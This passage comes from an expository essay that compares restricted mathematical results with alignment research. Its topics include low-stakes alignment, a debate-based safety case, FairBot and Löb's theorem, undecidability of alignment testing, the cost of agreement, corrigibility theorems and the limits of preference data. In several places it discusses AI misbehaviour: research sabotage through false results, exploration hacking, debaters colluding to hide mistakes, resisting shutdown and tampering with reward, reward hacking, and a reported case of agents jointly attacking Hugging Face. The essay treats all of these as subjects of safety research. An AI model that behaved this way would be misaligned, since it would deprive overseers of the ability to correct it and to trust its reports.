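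With this restriction, Christiano argues, the main difficulty is to find a good objective. Suppose that three decisions would lead to an outcome worth 100 if an aligned system made all of them. Now let the trained system take over one decision at a time, starting with the first:

| Trained system decides | Aligned system decides | Value of outcome | Loss from the latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
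| none | 1, 2, 3 | 100 | |
| 1 | 2, 3 | 97 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 96 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | none | 90 | 6 |

The total loss is 10, the sum of the losses from each decision. Each loss is the difference in value between the system's choice and an aligned system's choice, assuming good decisions follow, which is what a perfect objective would measure. So if training makes the system score nearly as well as the aligned one on the decisions it actually faces, the total loss is small.

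Training also has to work fast enough. If the training problem is convex (roughly, if the error is shaped like a single bowl), a standard theorem about learning from a stream of examples guarantees that total loss grows no faster than √T. When the inputs change, the system performs badly for a while and then adapts, so its developers don't have to foresee every difficult case.

The theorem does not apply to neural networks, because their training problem is not convex. Christiano expects a similar limit to hold anyway, because poor training would hurt aligned and misaligned systems alike, and any satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why an aligned system is not much harder to find than a misaligned one. No one can compute a perfect objective either, since the best decision may depend on facts that we learn only years later. His argument therefore reduces low-stakes alignment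 to finding an objective that stays good in every new situation the system enters, but one step of the reduction is unproven.

Christiano started with the restricted problem because it is no harder than the full one, and a researcher who gets stuck on it would probably have got stuck anyway. He could also define it precisely, whereas he did not know how to formulate the problem of preventing catastrophes. He also expected that a good objective would require finding out what the model knows, and that this would later help with models that behave well only until they have a chance to do harm.

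His restriction applies to the world and assumes nothing about the AI system. A researcher could instead assume that the system really tries to maximize its objective, but this presupposes something about the system the researcher wants to build, and it is hard to say what "trying" means in situations unlike those in training. Christiano thought this assumption might have led him to rely on rewarding models for very long-term predictions, which he considered basically a dead end.

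### Myopic systems

We can also restrict the problem to myopic systems, which optimize over a short horizon, such as the current answer. A myopic system would not accept a lower score now in exchange for more influence later, so it would have no reason to behave well during training just to pursue a different aim after release.

Low stakes limit the effects a decision can have, which is different from myopia, where the system ignores some of those effects. Christiano's objective scores each decision separately, but it isn't myopic, because each score includes all the later consequences. An objective that left these out would not penalize a recommender for content that makes its users miserable over a year. We could instead ask people to estimate the long-term effects and reward the system immediately for their approval. But the estimates would have to be accurate, so we would still need to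 find a good objective.

Training on short-term rewards does not guarantee a myopic system either. As with the coin, a system that has learned a longer-term goal could earn the same scores in training. Developers can do a lot to keep stakes low by choosing where they use a system, but they would have to produce myopia in the system itself and then verify it.

### What low stakes leave out

Many of the harms that worry alignment researchers could come from a single act, such as disabling the retraining process. Christiano accepts this and divides alignment roughly into low stakes and "handling catastrophes". Solving the first part does not solve the second. The low-stakes guarantee concerns an average, so it has the same weakness as the results about the share of zeros on the critical line. A system that acts well in all but one of a billion cases has a nearly perfect average, but it could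 still cause a catastrophe in the remaining case.

The stakes also depend on the system. A more capable model can do more harm with one decision, and a million copies of it can make many decisions before anyone retrains them. A setting that is low-stakes for one model may therefore not be low-stakes for its successor.

AI could still be dangerous even if every individual decision had low stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people there cannot understand what the AI systems are doing, the situation could still deteriorate step by step without anyone noticing in time. Low-stakes alignment would therefore be worth having even if it were the only part of the problem we could solve.

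*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds on Christiano's division. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours before sending back a report. They then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the agent discusses research ideas with the developers but cannot run code.

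The company trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question and a human judge decides who gets the reward. The safety case then makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
2. Debaters who play that well make mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the fraction small while the agent is in use.
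4. In this setting, so few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues find it plausible that the setting is low-stakes, but they do not think anyone can yet make a strong case for all four claims. For example, the first claim fails if a model deliberately avoids high-scoring strategies so that training will not reinforce them. They call this exploration hacking, and nobody knows how to rule it out reliably. A fully myopic model would not do it, because exploration hacking means giving up reward now to influence later training. Buhl and colleagues suggest that strong enough guarantees against exploration hacking might also help in high-stakes settings.

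The fourth claim needs evidence of its own. A single false result could do great harm if developers relied on it to build their next system. The claim also assumes that the datacentre is secure, and AI agents have already tried to break into other people's computers. Levine reports that in the July 2026 attack on the website Hugging Face, hundreds of agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site, and that no human had given them this goal.

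*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports a similar division. In one experiment, the AI model Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to do better in an audit of ten known kinds of failure. The trained model scored nearly as well as the released version. Rare and unknown failures are harder to fix because the automated researchers have no benchmark for measuring improvement. Some failures may also appear only after an agent has worked for days.

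A commenter on Christiano's post said existing techniques had mostly solved the low-stakes problem. The audit result gives this some support, but only for failures that developers already know how to measure. The low-stakes restriction gives researchers a condition they can check for a particular use of AI, and a training argument for cases that meet it. Nobody has yet extended that argument to single catastrophic acts.

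### The case for unlimited computation

In *Unbounded analysis*, Yudkowsky uses the history of computer chess to argue for ignoring the limits of real computers at first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves do not follow necessarily from the position as the steps of a calculation follow from one another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation of the game. He understood what kind of work a chess program has to do, even though no computer could finish that search and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

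Yudkowsky concludes that if we cannot solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, we are confused about the problem itself, and greater efficiency will not help. He thinks this is true of alignment, since nobody knows how to write a program that would be a well-intentioned AI even on an impossibly large computer. He therefore recommends looking for ways to solve parts of the problem with unlimited computation. One of his examples of progress is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's complete description of an agent that maximizes its reward with unlimited computation. Because the description is complete, researchers could point to misalignment in the agent.

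Unlimited computing power can't make a problem harder if only the program we are designing gets it, because the program can leave it unused. It may make the problem harder if everyone else gets it too. Public-key encryption seems secure against real attackers, but an attacker with unlimited computing power could find the private key by trying every possibility. An AI system that works against its supervisors resembles the attacker, so there might be a way to supervise it on real computers but no way to do so if computing power were unlimited.

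A solution that relies on unlimited computation can also be useless. For example, we can solve Clique by trying every group of people, but this doesn't help us determine whether P equals NP, because that question is entirely about efficiency.

Yudkowsky acknowledges some of the risks. Mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed because nobody can run the code, and a researcher may simplify away the confusing part of the problem. He regards a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign that this has happened. His example is the tiling agents problem, which is to describe an agent that builds a successor with the same goals. The problem is trivial if the agent can simulate its successor exactly, but then the agent must be larger than its successor, so each generation would be weaker than the last. He proposes stating what the simplification removed and adding it as a requirement, which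 here means that the agent must be able to approve a successor without predicting everything it will do.

Researchers then studied this version of the problem using first-order logic. A post in the online discussion *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* admits that such logic describes most real environments poorly and that nobody had a good bounded version. It defends the choice because logic has well-developed tools for reasoning about itself.

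Assuming unlimited computation hid a serious difficulty with debate. Buhl and colleagues recount that a polynomial-time judge can answer any question in NEXP with the help of two debaters who have unlimited computing power, play optimally and can cross-examine each other. Such debaters can find every flaw in an opponent's argument, but real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one can present an argument with a flaw that neither side can find. Buhl and colleagues base their safety case on a new kind of debate, in which one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns them probabilities. They believe that it avoids the problem, but only for questions whose answers do not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

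### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Researchers studying FairBot first assumed unlimited computation and later removed the assumption. FairBot is a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting earns one more point than cooperating whatever the other player does, so the usual prediction is that both will defect, even though both would do better if they cooperated.

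The situation changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they choose. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then adding a comment to one copy would end the cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It may search through proofs of any length, so no real computer could run it.

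When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, and we might expect both to defect. They actually cooperate, because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let □φ mean "φ has a proof". Löb's theorem states that if the axioms prove □φ → φ, then they prove φ. The proof goes as follows:

1. Construct a statement ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ is true". Gödel's method of encoding statements as numbers makes this kind of self-reference possible.
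2. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then the axioms also prove that ψ has a proof, since they are strong enough to check one. Together, these give a proof of φ. The axioms can carry out this reasoning themselves, so they prove □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption, the axioms prove □φ → φ. They therefore prove □ψ → φ.
4. That is what ψ states, so the axioms prove ψ.
5. Since ψ has a proof, the axioms prove □ψ, and by step 3 they prove φ.

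Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. Reading the programs is enough to prove □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B", so both FairBots find the proofs they need and cooperate. The argument uses only what the programs do, so it still works if they are written in different programming languages.

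The result depends on which action requires a proof. If a program instead cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects, the same argument shows that two copies of it defect against each other, even though it sounds more generous than FairBot.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could earn an extra point by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot would defect, because it could not find a proof that such a program cooperates. But proving that FairBot's search fails requires assuming that the axioms are consistent, which cannot be proved from the axioms themselves, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. For this check, PrudentBot therefore adds an axiom stating that the original ones are consistent. It cooperates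 with FairBot and with copies of itself.

### FairBot with a finite search

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) limited FairBot to proofs of at most k characters. When he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies would do, all of them either answered incorrectly at first or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Most expected both searches to end without finding a proof and both programs to defect. Critch showed that the copies cooperate if k is large enough.

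His proof follows the five steps above but tracks the length of each proof. The statement ψ now depends on k and refers only to proofs within a smaller limit, g(k). Steps 1 to 4 give a single proof that covers all large values of k, so its length does not depend on k. Applying it to a particular k mainly adds about log k symbols, to write k itself. A billion, for example, takes 30 binary digits. For large enough k, the result fits within g(k), so step 5 works, and the whole argument fits within k characters.

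The unbounded proof was therefore a step toward the bounded one. Critch also proved that different programs of this type cooperate with each other if each allows longer proofs when its opponent's program is longer.

The theorem shows that a threshold for k exists but doesn't give its size, and Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem. The search always ends, but it is too slow to be practical because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. With 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of only 100 characters.

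The theorem also makes assumptions about the proof system, such as how much longer a proof becomes when the system verifies it internally. In July 2026 the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof while checking a list of open problems for Levine. It suggested a repair, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, then chose a specific proof system and proved in Lean that two copies of the bounded FairBot cooperate. AI agents wrote most of the code. About 96,000 of its 159,000 lines prove that the system can internally verify a proof of length n with a proof whose length is at most a degree-16 polynomial in n. Critch had expected a length proportional to n, but the weaker limit is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs far shorter than k. The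 limit gives little idea of how large k must be in practice, however, since apart from very small values, k exceeds (log₂ k)¹⁶ only beyond about 2¹⁰⁹.

Barasz and colleagues had expected all their theorems to hold for finite searches with the right parameters, but this is still uncertain for PrudentBot, which needs a proof that its opponent's search fails. If every search has the same limit of k characters, a proof that the opponent's search found nothing may itself be longer than k. PrudentBot can no longer solve this by adding an axiom, as it did in the unbounded version. If the proof fits within the limit, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself; otherwise they all defect. Showing that it fits would settle an open question about how briefly a proof system can prove that it contains no short contradictions.

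Duclaux and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that programs can read each other's code. In their experiments, a program is told only the probability that it is facing each of eight programs. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with reaches a threshold, its level of caution. The researchers measured transparency on a scale from 0, where programs learn nothing about each other, to 1, where they know exactly whom they are facing.

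At a caution level of 0.5, full cooperation first became stable at a transparency of 0.14 when the information was about the programs' behaviour, and at 0.07 when it was about their code. At a caution level of 0.8, transparency about behaviour had to reach 0.48, and at a caution level of 1 the programs needed full transparency. These thresholds assume that the proofs of failed searches do not fit. The version of FairBot in these experiments is no longer safe from exploitation, because it may misidentify the program it is facing.

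Cooperation between AI systems is sometimes undesirable. Debate, for example, works only if the debaters expose each other's mistakes. If they can predict each other well enough to collude, the human judge may never hear about the mistakes. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that designers control what AI systems can learn about one another.

However, their programs are only a few lines long, and nobody can yet prove comparable statements about what a large neural network will do. The researchers hope that tools for studying the inner workings of neural networks will help make such proofs possible.

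## Impossibility results about alignment and what they rule out

Alignment has a few barriers that resemble relativization and natural proofs, but its best-known negative theorems are impossibility results. A barrier gives researchers a reason to change their methods, while an impossibility result gives them a reason to change their goal, usually to a weaker one.

### Why no test works for every program

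*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that we already have a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. The paper counts an AI system as aligned if it gives an acceptable output for every input. No program can decide for all AI systems whether they are aligned. This follows from a theorem Henry Rice proved in 1953: if some programs compute functions with a certain property and others don't, no program can always tell which do.

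The proof shows that a perfect alignment test would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard argument, which for alignment goes as follows:

1. Take any program P and an input w.
2. Write a new program Q that first runs P on w, whatever Q's own input is. If P finishes, Q then answers as some known aligned program would.
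3. If P finishes on w, Q always gives acceptable answers, so it is aligned. If P runs forever, Q never answers, so it is not aligned.
4. A test that could tell whether Q is aligned would therefore tell us whether P finishes.

The argument still works if a program that never answers is harmless. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses an agent that does nothing unless P finishes, in which case it does something catastrophic. The argument also relativizes, so even overseers with an oracle for the results of their oversight method could not test every agent that can use the same oracle.

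The theorem does not identify any particular program that we cannot check. Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Suppose an agent searches for a counterexample and misbehaves only if it finds one. Before Andrew Wiles completed his proof in 1994, nobody could have certified this agent as safe without proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Now its safety follows from Wiles's proof. Programmers also write programs together with proofs about them, as Breitner did with the proof checker con-leche. We can conclude little about a system built to be checkable from a worst-case theorem about all programs.

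### Building only what we can check

Melo and colleagues make this reply themselves. They propose building AI systems only from parts and operations that provably preserve the desired property. Their main example is halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, so a network with finitely many layers always finishes. If its input has L bits, we can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and ask the judge about each output. This makes alignment decidable but infeasible to check this way in practice, since a network that reads only 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

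An easier option is to run the judge while the system is in use and replace every rejected output with a harmless dummy. This makes the system aligned by construction, but it has to run the judge each time and is less useful whenever it returns a dummy. Agents also run in loops and may never stop, so developers have to force them to halt after a fixed number of steps. And a judge that checks one output at a time may approve every step of a plan that it would reject as a whole.

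Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining a judge that captures what people want, which is much of the alignment problem. They also point out that a decidable system need not be aligned, since the restriction only ensures that we could compute whether it is.

We could also ask only whether an agent can misbehave within a fixed number of steps. Nayebi states that a randomized program can decide this in polynomial time, even if the probability of misbehaviour must be exactly zero. That seems too strong, because such a program would give a fast randomized algorithm for 3-SAT. If an agent picks a random assignment for a 3-SAT formula and misbehaves when the assignment satisfies it, the agent is safe exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Random testing supports a weaker conclusion. After 3,000 runs without misbehaviour, we can be about 95% confident that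 the agent misbehaves in at most one run in 1,000.

### The cost of agreement

Other researchers assume that people and AI systems want to cooperate, and study how much they have to communicate. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational agents with the same prior (the probabilities they start from) cannot disagree if their estimates are common knowledge. Scott Aaronson later showed that about 1/(δε²) messages are enough to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,000 messages, however complicated the subject is.

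We can't expect people and AI systems to start from the same prior. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, therefore drops this assumption. His model has five parameters:

- M is the number of objectives, such as helpfulness and privacy.
- N is the number of agents, including both people and AI systems.
- ε is the largest difference between two estimates that counts as agreement.
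- δ is the allowed probability of missing that target.
- D is the number of states a task can be in, such as all the conversations a chatbot might have.

Each objective gives every state a score from 0 to 1. The agents have different private information about the true state, exchange messages, and update their beliefs. They succeed if, for every objective, every two agents' expected scores are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

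The most general lower bound is that, in the worst case, any method of communication needs at least a constant times MN² log(1/ε) bits. In the hard cases, agreement on one objective doesn't help with the others, so the cost is proportional to M. Every pair of agents has to agree, and the number of pairs grows roughly as N². The logarithm is the cost of precision. For example, it takes three bits to say which eighth of the scale a score is in. Ignoring the constant, the bound gives:

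| Objectives (M) | Agents (N) | Tolerance (ε) | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1/8 | 240 |
| 10 | 4 | 1/8 | 480 |
| 5 | 8 | 1/8 | 960 |
| 5 | 4 | 1/16 | 320 |

These numbers are small, and the bound becomes prohibitive only if M or N is enormous. If a state consists of 100 yes-or-no facts and every state needs its own objective, M is 2¹⁰⁰. Nayebi calls encoding all human values intractable in this sense. If AI systems have to agree with one human overseer but not with one another, the number of pairs grows as N instead of N², so he considers M the more serious problem.

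A stronger bound applies to agents who first work out a common prior through messages that each shift their beliefs only gradually. It replaces log(1/ε) with Dν + log(1/ε), where ν measures how far apart the priors are. With D = 1,000 states and ν = 0.5, the bound in the first row of the table rises from 240 to 40,240 bits.

The last lower bound applies to agents with limited computing power, who learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. If two agents disagree only about an event with probability one in a million, they need about a million samples to find the disagreement. In the worst case, the number of samples grows exponentially with D. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system scores well in ways its designers did not intend, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough space of states. He recommends focusing on the states where mistakes would be most dangerous.

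Agreement is still possible. Nayebi gives a procedure by which agents with unlimited computing power always reach it, using at most about MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. For agents with limited computing power who must look almost like perfect reasoners, he calculates a running time with about 19 trillion digits, even for two agents and one objective. But this is an upper bound for his own procedure, so it doesn't rule out faster ones.

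### Do the assumptions favour alignment?

Some of the assumptions make alignment easier than it really is. The agents reason perfectly and sincerely, and their messages arrive without errors. Neither people nor AI systems are like this, but Nayebi argues that the best case is worth studying because if agreement is hard even for ideal agents, it can only be harder for agents that make mistakes or lie.

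That reply works for the agents but not for the objectives. The lower bounds are for the worst case, so they show only that some objectives and priors are hard to agree on. Real human values are related to one another, and people and AI models learn about them from much of the same text. Agreement is harder for real agents than for ideal ones, but having real objectives instead of worst-case ones may more than make up for that.

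Agreement also differs from alignment. A person and an AI system may agree on a wrong estimate, or the system may disagree with the person and defer anyway.

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader suggested that a model could learn most of what it needs about human values in pretraining, its initial training on huge amounts of text. Developers would then only have to point to the right part of what it knows. Nayebi replied that the lower bound applies wherever the bits come from. The reader agreed but said that some bits are much easier to get than others, since 30 trillion tokens (pieces of words) contain about 10¹⁵ bits. A million objectives, 100 agents and a tolerance of 1/1,000 give a bound of about 10¹¹ bits, again ignoring the constant. Most of the text is not about values, but the general bound alone does not rule out learning a very long list of values.

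### Corrigibility as a narrower goal

In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi recommended small sets of objectives for particular settings and suggested corrigibility as one that most people could accept. An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it and shut it down. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for corrigibility. The system shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing the off switch, and doesn't cause the switch to be pressed. Any systems it creates also obey shutdown commands. Apart from this, it pursues its normal goal.

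Nayebi first proves that an agent maximizing a single reward cannot meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, shutdown gives a reward of 0 forever, and the agent can tamper with its reward to get more than twice the largest genuine reward. An agent that expects positive rewards therefore resists shutdown, and it gains by tampering.

He then gives the agent five objectives in order of priority. The weights below are one choice that satisfies his conditions if the task's value is between −10 and 10 and every irreversible step lowers the score on the fourth objective by at least 0.5.

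| Objective | Range | Weight | Largest effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for human approval | −1 to 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Keep the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 43 | 43 |
| Say only true things | −1 to 1 | 42 | 84 |
| Avoid irreversible effects | −1 to 0 | 41 | 41 |
| Do the task well | −10 to 10 | 1 | 20 |

The agent loses 200 points if it acts without approval, and it can gain at most 188 from the other four objectives combined. Lying takes away 84 points, while the agent can gain at most 61 from the two objectives below honesty. An irreversible step takes away at least 20.5 points, slightly more than the agent can gain from the task. In a single round, the agent's best strategy is therefore to wait for approval, leave the switch alone, tell the truth, avoid irreversible steps, and do the task as well as it can within those limits. This holds even if the human makes mistakes.

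A corrigible system can still do harm, since people may approve harmful actions. To show that the system does no harm on average, Nayebi also assumes that the overseer shuts it down whenever continuing has a lower expected value than stopping, and that shutting it down is not itself harmful on average.

Corrigibility has only five objectives, so it avoids the problem of a large M. A large D is still a problem because the system has to learn, for example, what is true in every situation it might discuss. Nayebi says current measures of honesty and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but that agents working for hours will need better data.

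The weighted total is itself a single number, so the earlier theorem rules out single rewards only under its own assumptions about shutdown and tampering. The games in the positive results directly reward waiting for approval and include no action that overwrites the reward.

### How strong are the guarantees?

If the system learns the objectives imperfectly, the limit on its probability of failure is proportional to the error. But the weights magnify errors. With the weights above, misjudging the first objective by 0.01 changes the total by 1 point, which raises the limit above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Multiplying the first four weights by ten lowers the limit to about 37%.

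The theorem for many rounds needs a much stricter condition. It involves a discount factor γ, which is the weight the agent gives to the next round relative to the current one. One requirement is that the safety margin for irreversible steps exceeds 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the first four weights and the largest weighted task value. The margin is at most the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times the fourth weight. Therefore 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9.

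The theorem therefore covers only very myopic agents. Its limit on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ = 0.1, the limit is 11,111 times as high for five rounds as for one. A separate result concerns a meter of loss of control that runs from 0 to 1. If none of the other failures occurs, the probability that the meter rises above 0.9 within 100 rounds is at most 99.6%, so the result barely limits the risk.

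The guarantee of net benefit over many rounds is weaker still. Nayebi says it is meaningful only if the lowest expected task value after any safe history is at least the largest value a single step can have. By his definitions, the lowest expected value can't exceed that maximum, so the condition holds only if every safe history gives the best possible result and the system makes no errors.

In the online discussion, a reader objected that an agent that cares about the future can nearly always make its first objective slightly more secure, so it might never get to the others. Nayebi answered that the four safety objectives each test a single step, so waiting for approval fully satisfies the first one in each round, whatever happens later. The reader accepted this but said the challenge was to build an actual AI system that is myopic in the right way. The limit on γ supports that concern.

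Another reader wanted the list to include not killing everyone. Nayebi said this could be one of the measures that make up the fourth objective, and that killing everyone would also score badly on many of the other measures. But the fourth objective is an average. If human survival were one of 100 measures and nothing else changed, losing it would lower the total score by only 0.41 points with the weights above. The weights would have to be far larger to prevent trading human survival for gains elsewhere.

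Nayebi describes his framework as the first implementable one with provable guarantees over many steps and with incomplete information. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had already constructed agents that satisfy all five requirements, and a sixth, in a different setting. It also describes an agent that meets every requirement and is still less corrigible than we would like, so the list may be incomplete.

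### Theorems about particular methods

Undecidability and the communication bounds limit what any method can achieve in the worst case, but neither shows that a particular family of alignment techniques must fail. Other theorems come closer to showing that.

One impossibility result comes from relativization. When an AI system tries to prove to an overseer that its work is good, some steps may depend on human judgement, which acts as an oracle. The protocol behind IP = PSPACE then fails because the verifier would need the values of a polynomial that extends the oracle. A person can judge whether an answer is polite, but not how polite a point halfway between two answers is. Fortnow and Sipser's oracle rules out any other single-prover protocol that works for every oracle.

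*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) reports that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute considers an interactive proof relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes. The opposite holds for P versus NP, where a proof that relativizes cannot succeed. Adding a second prover avoids the barrier, because debate relativizes. In the original version of debate, an honest debater might need unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, objects that these protocols leave out computations with no record short enough for a person to check.

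The clearest limits on a widely used family concern preference data, in which people say which of two answers is better but not by how much. Suppose a model cannot tell three questions apart and has to use the same strategy for all of them:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Strategy B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 |

A wins two of the three comparisons, but B is better overall. If B's score on the third question were 0.1, the result of each comparison would stay the same, but A would be better overall. No training method that uses only the comparisons can distinguish these cases.

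Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove a general version in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies and further training as learning which one to use for each question. For any such model and any training method that uses only comparisons, the trained model falls short of the best possible one on some objective by a factor of at least a constant times the square root of the number of strategies. This shortfall remains even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, though a small number of numerical ratings helps.

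In an experiment with 50 reasoning questions, an AI model standing in for human raters usually preferred a correct answer that went straight to the solution over an equally correct one that went back to check earlier steps. Training on these comparisons would discourage such checking, which helps on harder problems. Zhao and colleagues think this limitation may not affect safety training.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies users who want different things. A parameter β describes how reliably users choose the answer they prefer. At β = 10, a user who values one answer 0.1 more than another chooses it 73% of the time. If each user makes only one comparison at this β, every alignment method has cases where users get only about a fifth of the best achievable average value.

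The worst-case loss of two standard methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization, can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing the pairs it has no limit. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee with the same kind of data. The position paper *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* argues that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse values, run in polynomial time, and stay robust to attacks and unfamiliar inputs.

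Some theorems do show that a specific family of techniques must fall short. Like the natural proofs barrier, the results on preference data show that a feature shared by many existing methods limits what they can achieve. They also suggest a remedy, such as adding a few numerical ratings. But the two theorems concern average value in the worst case. A model can fall well short of the best average without being dangerous, so neither theorem shows that training on comparisons must produce an unsafe system.

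## How to tell a stepping stone from a dead end

For training on comparisons, researchers have theorems that show how far the method can fall short. Most alignment methods have nothing like this, so a researcher with a restricted result has to judge its prospects before anyone knows the general solution. The mathematical cases suggest five questions to ask at that point:

1. Where does the proof use the restriction?
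2. Would the same argument also prove something false?
3. Does a reduction lead from the general problem to the special case?
4. Has anyone calculated a ceiling on the method?
5. Does the special case keep the structure that makes the problem hard?

Any of these signs can mislead. The equations of fluid flow are a good test of them because mathematicians solved the two-dimensional case long ago, proved a barrier for three dimensions in 2014, and settled the three-dimensional problem in 2026.

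### Where does the proof use the restriction?

Stepanov's proof relies on the restriction to curves when it takes derivatives, so anyone who wanted to adapt it to the integers knew what to replace. Christiano's argument for low-stakes alignment relies on the low-stakes assumption when it treats a small average loss as harmless.

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid that keeps its volume, such as water. Each bit of fluid speeds up or slows down because of pressure, friction with its neighbours and any outside force. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) sets out two possibilities for three-dimensional fluid flow with no outside force. Either every flow that starts smooth stays smooth forever, or some such flow develops a *singularity* (also called blow-up), where the velocity or one of its rates of change becomes infinite after a finite time.

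If the fluid moves in a plane, every flow stays smooth. The proof relies on kinetic energy, which can only fall when there is no outside force, because friction turns it into heat. To see why this works in two dimensions and not in three, take any flow that satisfies the equations. We get another one by shrinking it, raising its speeds by the same factor, and making everything happen sooner by the square of that factor. For a factor of ten:

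| | Original | Small copy |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1 | 1/10 |
| Speed | 1 | 10 |
| Duration | 1 | 1/100 |
| Energy in two dimensions | 1 | 1 |
| Energy in three dimensions | 1 | 1/10 |

The energy is the squared speed added up over the fluid's area or volume. The squared speed is 100 times as high in the copy, while the copy's area is a hundredth of the original's and its volume is a thousandth.

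Suppose a flow could turn into a copy of itself a tenth the size, which then turned into a still smaller copy, and so on. Each step would take a hundredth as long as the one before. If the first took a second, all of them together would take 1 + 1/100 + 1/10,000 + … seconds, which is less than 1.02, and the speed would grow without limit in that time. In three dimensions, each copy needs only a tenth of the energy of the one before, so there is enough even if friction uses up most of the rest. In two dimensions, each copy needs as much energy as the one before, so there isn't enough once friction has used some.

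The full proof has to exclude every other kind of blow-up too. Let y measure how steeply the velocity varies from place to place, squared and added up over the whole fluid. Friction uses up energy at a rate proportional to y, so the total of y over time cannot exceed a fixed limit. In two dimensions, the percentage growth rate of y is at most a constant times y, so the total growth of y is limited too. In three dimensions, the bound is a constant times y², and a limit on the total of y does not limit the total of y². For example, if y grows like 1/√(T − t) as the time t approaches T, the total of y is finite but the total of y² is infinite. The proof therefore depends on the restriction to two dimensions through the exponent of y in the bound on its growth rate.

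Energy arguments also work for some restricted problems in three dimensions. Tao (2014) notes in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation* that they succeed if the flow starts out small enough, or if friction is stronger than in a real fluid. Ordinary friction damps a ripple at a rate proportional to 1/w², where w is the ripple's width. Energy arguments succeed if the rate is instead proportional to 1/w^2.5, because small copies of a flow then need as much energy as the original.

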